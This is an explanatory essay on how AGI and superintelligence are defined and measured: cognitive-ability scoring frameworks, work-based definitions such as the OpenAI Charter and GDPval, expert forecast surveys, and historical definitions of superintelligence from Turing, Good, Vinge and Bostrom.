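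### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5's results are uneven within the domains as well as between them. In hearing, it got all four points for transcribing speech and two of three for its own speaking voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. In memory retrieval, it lost all four points for accuracy because it often made things up. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that it invented answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts.

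A system can score zero in the framework and still have considerable ability, though below human level. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, but Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8 per cent on part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE. An earlier model, GPT-4o, had scored 43.8 per cent, and people average 88.9 per cent.

The zero for long-term memory storage reflects a more basic limitation. Developers fix a model's internal settings after training, so nothing it reads in a conversation changes them. The tests require a system to recall the name of a person it met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel from an earlier session, or a way of formatting balance sheets that the user explained that week. GPT-5 could hold a very long text during a conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues count that as working memory. They argue that it takes too much computation and is too unreliable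 for tasks that build up information over weeks. As one alternative, they mention adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's settings as it gains experience.

Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to deal with most of GPT-5's other weaknesses, but they think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, puts the chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. Even with full marks in the other nine domains, such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage.

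Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures. Judging by their ARC-AGI results, the leading models of 2026 would probably score higher on reasoning, but those results don't show whether the models can store memories.

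### How much should one weakness count?

Adding up the scores lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. This fits badly with Hendrycks and colleagues' own analogy of the mind as an engine whose weakest parts limit its power.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of two scores, or the tenth root of the product of ten. If a system is scored out of 10 on two abilities, scores of 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or 10 and 0 all have an ordinary average of 5, but their geometric means are 5, 3 and 0. GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean is 0. GPT-4's is also 0, so the geometric mean doesn't show the 30-point improvement between them.

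Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a middle way using a family of averages. Each score *s* is a fraction of full marks, *n* is the number of domains, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

**AGI(p) = ((1/n) × Σ sᵖ)^(1/p)**

At *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the results for values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24. The calculation uses a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.

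Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent after replacing its zero score with a millionth of full marks. Without the replacement, the mean would be 0. Using a billionth would give 8 per cent and a hundredth would give 39, so the result depends mostly on the replacement value. The overall score depends less on this choice and would still be about 22 per cent with a true zero.

Fourati supports the lower figure by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things. Newer models have since passed 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but this does not show that their abilities have become almost perfectly balanced.

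The geometric mean also depends on how researchers divide up the mind. The list of sixteen broad abilities treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, although some later versions of CHC separate them. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together, GPT-5 would have scored 20 per cent for memory and had no zeros, giving it a geometric mean of 54 per cent. Finer divisions lower the score. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the skills within hearing, GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60 per cent to nearly 0, largely because it has no points for rhythm or music.

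People can score zero too. Someone born deaf might get 0 for hearing, which would make their geometric mean 0, but they are plainly a general intelligence. A zero for memory is harder to judge. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, an American, could form almost no new lasting memories. He still had an above-average IQ but could not live independently. His case suggests that a zero for memory storage indicates a severe disability but doesn't prove that a mind lacks general intelligence.

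### Weights and repeated tests

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, compares intelligence to a biological species. Members of a species share many traits, and mechanisms such as reproduction keep those traits occurring together. On this "homeostatic" account, intelligence is a cluster of abilities together with the mechanisms that keep them working when conditions change. Some abilities are more central to the cluster than others, so Reynolds objects to giving all ten domains the same weight.

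Reynolds's example weights are based mainly on how closely each ability is linked to g in people. Reasoning gets 14 per cent, knowledge and mathematics 13 each, memory storage 7 and speed 6. With these weights GPT-5's score rises from 57 to about 64, because most of its weak domains, including speed, vision and both kinds of long-term memory, count for less. Its zero for memory storage lowers its score by 7 points instead of 10. This seems inconsistent with Reynolds's own argument that a system that cannot retain anything is missing something essential. Nearly everyone can form lasting memories, so differences between people are a poor guide to what a mind would be like without them.

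Reynolds also proposes repeated testing, which measures memory more directly. A tester teaches a system something new, checks that the system has learned it, and tests the system again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. A system that scores 80 per cent at first and then 60, 40 and 20 has kept 75, 50 and 25 per cent of its original score, an average of 50 per cent.

The same approach can show how much a system depends on outside help. In one of Reynolds's invented examples, two systems score 80 per cent with all their aids, but without them one falls to 65 and the other to 20. The first was using its aids to improve an ability it already had, while the second had little ability of its own. Researchers could test part of the argument about notes and databases this way, though people would still disagree about whether a system should have to work without them.

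None of these changes would affect what counts as AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. A system with full marks in every domain scores 100 under equal weights, Reynolds's weights or the geometric mean, and a system with any weakness scores less. The choice only affects how close to AGI an imperfect system seems. Hendrycks and colleagues say other weightings could be reasonable. They also advise evaluators to publish the full profile, which shows GPT-5's zero without any calculation.

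### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues, another group at Google DeepMind, avoid the problem of the total by reporting only a profile. They argue that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text, movement and the control of a computer
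- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once. The list does not include mathematics or reading as separate faculties. It also leaves out speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it for every faculty. They left out creativity as a faculty because judgements of quality are so subjective.

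Their evaluation has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system has not seen the answers, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is.

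Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. It would also be more consistent than most people. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true figure is higher, but it must still be well below half. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, which hardly any person could match. They do not call either profile AGI.

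The framework offered a plan for testing but no results. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests, especially for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 they launched a competition to fill these gaps on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. They offered $200,000 in prizes, with entries due by April 16 and results scheduled for June 1. Entrants designed tests and could try them on leading models. Even a very good entry could cover only part of one faculty, and a full profile would still need the comparison with humans.

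### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A test designed for people can measure something else when a machine takes it. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common IQ test, shows a grid of abstract shapes with one missing and asks which shape completes the pattern. Psychologists can use it to measure reasoning because most people who take it see the shapes without effort, so mistakes usually come from failing to find the pattern's rule.

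AI models did worse than most people on the original picture puzzles. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people, according to Khoja and Hiscott. The picture versions had mainly tested the models' vision. Khoja and Hiscott also describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. The models' scores dropped sharply, though people would hardly notice the difference. A low score on a reasoning test is therefore poor evidence of weak reasoning unless someone has checked that the system can perceive the question.

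High scores can also mislead because a model may have seen a test, or one very like it, in the text it learned from. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions, and Burnell and colleagues prefer to keep them secret. Both methods guard against memorised answers, but neither shows that a task needs the same ability in a machine as in a person.

The theory behind the tests is also based entirely on people. Human abilities tend to go together, so a person who does well on ten varied tests will probably do reasonably well on an eleventh. Machines may not follow the same pattern. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, a combination very rare in people. Results on *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, were uneven in a milder way. Kimi K2.5 was the best model at creative problem solving but did not reach the top five in any other area, and no model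 led in every area.

Some researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collects the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. The models are hard to compare because developers keep replacing benchmarks, and only 19 models had results on all five main tests. Even a strong general factor would be hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many AI abilities are closely related to the computing power used in training. Models trained with more computing power might do better at everything, much as richer schools may get better results in every subject, without any single mental ability behind the pattern.

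Morris and colleagues suspected that many psychological tests would not be valid for computers, and preferred to test systems on tasks that people value in real life. Burnell and colleagues still see a use for cognitive tests, because these tests can help explain why a system fails. But they do not think such tests can show whether a system is ready for a particular job, so they recommend also testing it on the job's actual tasks from start to finish.

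## Can AGI be defined by the work it can do?

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system on the actual tasks of a job, which avoids having to decide which mental ability a test measures. Under some definitions of AGI, a machine is generally intelligent if it can do enough of what people are paid to do, regardless of how it works internally.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson proposed an early version of this idea in 2005. His "employment test" measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. The sample came from an American job bank that listed more than 1,500 jobs, according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

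Nilsson did not say how to judge whether a machine does a job acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggests using a vocational exam for each economically important job. For lorry driving, this could be the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence. A machine that passed 300 of 1,500 exams would score 20 per cent.

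Nilsson wanted his employment test to replace Turing's test, in which a machine does better if it makes deliberate mistakes. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) explains that Nilsson cared about whether a machine could do the useful things that people do, not whether it could fool anyone. Deliberate mistakes would make a machine worse at a job such as financial examiner. The employment test also covers work that typed messages cannot show, such as cleaning a house.

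Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. His answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those jobs. No single human does all of them, which MIRI admits makes the test a bit unfair. But MIRI thinks many unusually skilled people could pass nearly any of the exams given a lifetime to prepare for each. A machine that learned much faster than a person could prepare for them all.

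Jobs also disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did, so Nilsson decided that the test should measure whether machines could do a job, not whether employers had automated it. A collection of 1,500 separate programs, each useless outside its own job, could still get a perfect score. Nilsson hoped researchers would build "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any job, but the score would not show whether they had.

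### What the OpenAI Charter leaves open

The best-known definition of AGI based on work comes from OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each part of that phrase can be read in several ways.

"Highly autonomous" sets no minimum for how long a system must work alone or limit on how much supervision it may have. A system might run a company's accounts for a month but need a manager's approval for every payment. OpenAI leaders Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead in *The OpenAI Mission*. A washing machine is automated because it runs a fixed programme without help, but few people would call it autonomous.

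"Outperform humans" does not specify which humans, or whether a system has to be better, faster or cheaper. A program might draft better contracts than most lawyers but cost ten times as much, so few clients would use it. Outperforming people is also a stricter requirement than matching them. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition but accept work "at or above human level".

"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest part to interpret. It probably means more than half of all work that has economic value, though it could mean the most valuable work. Even on the first reading, someone has to decide what to count. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five occupations, and an AI system can do the work of three of those occupations better than people can.

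| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Can the AI system do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 15 | $140,000 | $2,100,000 | Yes |
| Accountant | 15 | $100,000 | $1,500,000 | Yes |
| Proofreader | 5 | $60,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Cleaner | 35 | $30,000 | $1,050,000 | No |
| Care worker | 30 | $35,000 | $1,050,000 | No |

The system is AGI if we count occupations, of which it can do 60 per cent, or work measured by pay, of which it can do 65 per cent, but not if we count workers, because it can do the jobs of only 35 per cent of them. If physical work is excluded, its score is 100 per cent. OpenAI's definition does not exclude physical work, and it is unclear whether unpaid work counts, such as looking after one's own children.

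Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an "Economic Turing Test" that settles some of these questions. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI (Fletcher and Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*). Mann's threshold is passing the test for half of all "money-weighted" jobs. The system in the example could reach that threshold without being able to clean a room.

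Counting by money has a drawback, because AI can change the price of work. Suppose competition between AI companies cuts the price of programming, accounting and proofreading by 90 per cent, while customers buy the same amount. Spending on those three falls from $3.9 million to $390,000, and spending on cleaning and care stays at $2.1 million. Measured by money, the system now does only 16 per cent of the work, although it is as capable as before. A definition that uses current prices could therefore prevent any system from ever qualifying as AGI.

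New jobs cause a similar problem. Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, expects AI to transform work before it replaces people, partly by creating new occupations and tasks. The list of work keeps growing if the definition includes these, but excluding them requires a fixed list from a particular year, and narrow machines may eventually be able to do most of the work on it. For example, most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and machinery such as tractors and combine harvesters now does most of what they did.

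OpenAI sometimes defines AGI without mentioning work. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out jobs, money and autonomy. A system could meet this definition but not the company's work-based one, or vice versa.

### High-level machine intelligence

Researchers who survey experts about the future of AI need a definition that respondents can understand quickly. Müller and Bostrom (2016) invented the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" because respondents might associate it with a particular group or set of opinions. They defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human".

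One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people have, which is the difference between 60 and 35 per cent in the example. The 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI.

Later surveys used the term HLMI for a higher standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, defines HLMI as machines that can, without human help, do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Its dates for HLMI therefore can't be compared with those from the earlier survey. A machine that could do the work of most professions as well as an average worker, but at twice the cost, would meet the older definition but not the newer one.

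### Two questions, 69 years apart

The largest survey in this series shows how much the wording can matter. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some answered a question about HLMI, again defined by every task. Others answered one about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and concerned what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

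Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. In the combined forecast, the probability that machines could do every task reached 50 per cent in 2047, and the probability that they could do every occupation reached 50 per cent in 2116. The group had found similar gaps between the two dates in its earlier surveys.

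| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strange because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. If machines could do everything a surgeon does, from examining patients to operating on them, better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would be left for the surgeon. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go.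 Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more difficult.

An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds two possible misunderstandings. Respondents may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or they may have answered the question about occupations as if it were about adoption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, considers a version of the second explanation, in which respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job.

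Respondents could plausibly have confused feasibility with adoption, because professional readers have done it too. Sarma and colleagues write that the estimate for full automation requires "economic deployment", although the question ruled that out. But their mistake doesn't show how many of the 69 years came from confusion, and nobody has tested the explanations separately.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to reach given probabilities, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within given numbers of years. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

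These dates reflect what researchers believed in 2023. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected too little progress. His comparison covers short-term forecasts, so it cannot show that 2047 is too late, but it is a reason not to treat that date as a current estimate.

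### Newer surveys and forecasting sites

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has a more precise definition than the older surveys. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, an AGI must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025.
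- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition specifies the year, the point of comparison and the price, and excludes physical work. It is stricter than the Charter because it requires success in every non-physical occupation, but more lenient about cost than the HLMI surveys. A footnote to the same post describes a different standard, under which a system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

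The survey took place in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The date by which AGI is more likely than not must be later, because these medians leave out the 20 per cent chance of no agreement. It is roughly 2057, based on the experts' published figures.

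Other forecasters define their milestones differently. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, as Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can score such predictions. Even a definition that seems clear can change within a page. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares researchers' forecasts, but its chart caption says "most cognitive labor" rather than "all".

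Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a system that a company built in secret would not settle the question. The conditions have little to do with employment. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

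*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines its "Automated Coder" milestone by an employer's choice rather than a list of tasks. The milestone is reached when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was mid-2028. The choice shows how valuable the AI is, but not necessarily that it can do everything the engineers do. An accounting firm might rather lose all its clerks than all its computers, even though a computer cannot do a clerk's whole job.

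### Transformative AI

Some writers define the goal by AI's effects on the economy and society. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of such definitions, quotes his explanation that AI could be transformative "despite lacking many abilities humans have". A set of narrow systems might therefore qualify if it made energy and medicine very cheap, but an AGI that its developers never released would not, unless it changed the world in some other way.

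Mann also prefers the term "transformative AI", but his test measures hiring rather than economic change. An AI agent could persuade employers to hire it for half of all money-weighted jobs before the economy had changed much. In that case, AI would meet Mann's threshold years before Karnofsky's.

LEAP measures effects on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale instead of with a single threshold. The scale puts credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts in the 2026 survey gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach Level 9 or 10 by 2040. The same panel's median forecast was about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a mean and the other combines medians, but they suggest that some experts expect enormous effects from systems that would not count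 as AGI.

### Tests built from real work

Researchers can now test AI systems on real work instead of relying on forecasts and imagined exams. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. A task might ask for a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan, and include the files needed to produce it. Other professionals compare the AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of cases.

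The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month later, produced a very different result. It consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development, and that had taken them almost 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

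Much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to test. A GDPval task is usually one well-specified document, while a freelance project may require dozens of files that work together, many of them visual. A client who needs plans for a building will not pay for half of them. Both scores describe models from 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since, but the scores still show why a system that can do 48 per cent of the tasks may not be able to do 48 per cent of the jobs.

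Even GDPval leaves out much of what an employee does, such as finding out what a client really wants or noticing that the instructions are wrong. Neither test covers physical work. Another approach starts with O*NET, the American government's database of the tasks in each occupation. People with experience of a job then judge whether an AI system's output is usable without human correction. That is closer to what an employer needs to know before removing a person from the process.

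METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the record was 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The median forecast from the survey's expert panel was 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

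The median expert also expected models to reach tasks of eight hours by 2030. Kokotajlo thought the task length was doubling every four months, and at that rate a model would reach eight hours about five and a half months after Mythos, in the autumn of 2026. But these are all software tasks with results that testers can check, so they are a poor guide to progress in occupations such as nursing or teaching.

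### Is economic value a measure of intelligence?

François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, accepts that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but calls it "an incorrect measure of intelligence". Some of the most valuable inventions in economic history have no general ability, which supports his view. The electric motor replaced an enormous amount of human labour, and spreadsheets do calculations that once took whole offices of people. It is therefore impossible to tell from the size of an economic effect whether a general machine or many narrow ones produced it.

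Money can also be a poor measure of AI's effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. Most of the tools were free or nearly free, so company revenue leaves out most of that benefit. A company can also make large profits from a narrow product, which is one reason that meeting the $100 billion profit threshold for AGI in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft would be weak evidence of intelligence.

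Adoption also lags behind ability, since customers have to trust a system and firms have to reorganise around it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, also writing for the OECD, argues that human-level ability may not predict whether a system will replace workers, because new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did. For example, a washing machine does not scrub clothes on a board, so a test of scrubbing would not have shown its importance.

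Supporters of work-based definitions can reply that governments need to know about AI's effects more than about its intelligence. A finance ministry has to plan for lost jobs and lower income tax revenue whether the cause is one general system or a thousand narrow ones. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reports that, in the fastest scenarios experts considered, economic growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War while labour force participation fell.

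This reply works better for labour policy than for safety and security policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend that retraining programmes respond to what happens in the labour market, but that safety and security measures follow what AI systems can do. A system that could help someone attack a power grid would be dangerous as soon as it was finished, even if it had not yet replaced any workers.

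## What is superintelligence, and must it be smarter than all of humanity together?

Definitions of AGI compare a machine with an ordinary adult, a skilled worker or a leading professional. Superintelligence (ASI) means something well beyond that, but writers disagree about whether the machine has to outperform any one person, the best expert in every field, or the whole of humanity working together. These standards are far apart because groups can do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner.

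### How the idea developed

Turing raised the possibility in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought that once machines started to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people should expect the machines to take control. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him as saying that the prospect was "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would be within the next thousand years.

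The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) as one far better than "any man however clever" at every intellectual activity. He expected it to contain a huge artificial neural network and to learn from rewards and punishments, much like Turing's child machine. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that this value could be negative ("the sign is uncertain"), since the machine might also make the human race redundant.

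Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. In 1993, when that looked unlikely, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge offered a new forecast at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from networks that "wake up", from close links between people and machines, or from biological changes to the human brain. He borrowed the word "singularity" for its arrival because he thought nobody could predict what would follow.

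Vinge also distinguished "weak" from "strong" superhumanity. A mind like a person's that runs a million times faster is weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would require a better mind, and he doubted that speed could substitute for it, asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight."

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. By the mid-2040s, he thought, $1,000 would buy that much computing power, and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. That spending would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains, but the comparison doesn't show what the machines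 could do with it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the definition that people now quote most often. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human mental performance in nearly every area of interest. He described three forms:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. This is Vinge's weak superhumanity.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual across many general areas.
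- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, as people are compared with other animals.

### One person, the best experts or everyone

"Smarter than any person" can mean more capable overall than any individual, or better than the best expert in every field. Nobody is an expert in everything, so a system with the skills of a good lawyer, a good chemist and a good engineer would meet the first standard, even if every field still had people who were better at it. Genewein and colleagues think that a system that matched but did not exceed expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. To meet the second standard, a system would also have to outdo the leading lawyers at law and the leading chemists at chemistry.

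Good's definition sets this second standard, since "any man however clever" includes the best chemist when the subject is chemistry. Other definitions fit as follows:

| Whom the system must beat | Definitions and forecasts |
|---|---|
| Any one person, judged overall | Elon Musk's 2024 forecast of AI "smarter than any single human" |
| The best expert in every field | Good's ultraintelligent machine; Bostrom's superintelligence; the top Level of AGI (Morris and colleagues); Yudkowsky and Soares (2025); Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" |
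| People working together | Genewein and colleagues' ASI, for groups of tens of thousands; Kurzweil's 2045 forecast and Musk's AI "smarter than all humans combined", for the whole of humanity |

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of problem that involves predicting or steering the world. They are the best-known advocates of stopping work on superintelligence, but their definition does not require it to outperform humanity as a whole.

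Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the copies together a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but he compared each copy with an individual genius. A few million such minds might well outperform humanity, which has far fewer Nobel Prize winners, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

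The phrase "all humans", which also appears in a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, can mean each person separately or everyone together. Musk avoided this ambiguity by specifying "combined". He expected AI to pass any single human in 2025 and all humans combined by 2029, roughly four years later.

For some tasks, outperforming the best expert is almost the same as outperforming all of humanity together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Chess is hard to divide among many players, so a program that beats the world champion could probably beat everyone playing together. But a machine could know more about wings than any engineer and still be far less able to design an airliner than the thousands of people who work on the whole aircraft.

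### Google DeepMind's standard

Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed definition based on groups. They mark two rough regions on the scale of intelligence that has AIXI at its far end. Their "AGI" is the median-human level that Morris and colleagues call "Competent", and their "ASI" is a system that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually all areas of human activity.

At a minimum, their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years, a hundred times what Doug Lenat thought it would take to enter common sense into Cyc by hand. The group may leave a task to its best member if one person would do it better than a crowd, so a poorly organised vote like the one against Kasparov would not lower the standard.

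One reason to compare AI with groups of people is that an AI system can itself be a group. Language models already run as huge numbers of instances at once, and it is hard to say whether a million instances of one model are one system or a million. Comparing them with a large organisation avoids that question.

Genewein and colleagues fix the tools and textbooks at those of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on what humanity can do would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. They think ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough for the experts to build an ASI first. The actual decade supports this view, since researchers had only reached GPT-3 by 2020, even with much better chips than in 2010.

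A machine could beat such a group and still leave people with something useful to contribute, so a standard that required human obsolescence would be even stricter. In chess, for example, people could still improve a machine's play after machines had overtaken them. Vinge proposed in 1993 that people and computers should enter tournaments as teams. In 2005, eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, two amateurs with ordinary computers won such a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers.

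Genewein and colleagues admit that nobody could run the test they describe, because it would occupy an organisation the size of a large company for a decade. They also doubt that people who gave an ASI only everyday tasks would recognise it as one. The standard based on individual experts is much easier to check, at least one field at a time, because experts can compete with a machine directly.

### Good's argument, step by step

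Good was less interested in the definition than in what would follow from it. His argument has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

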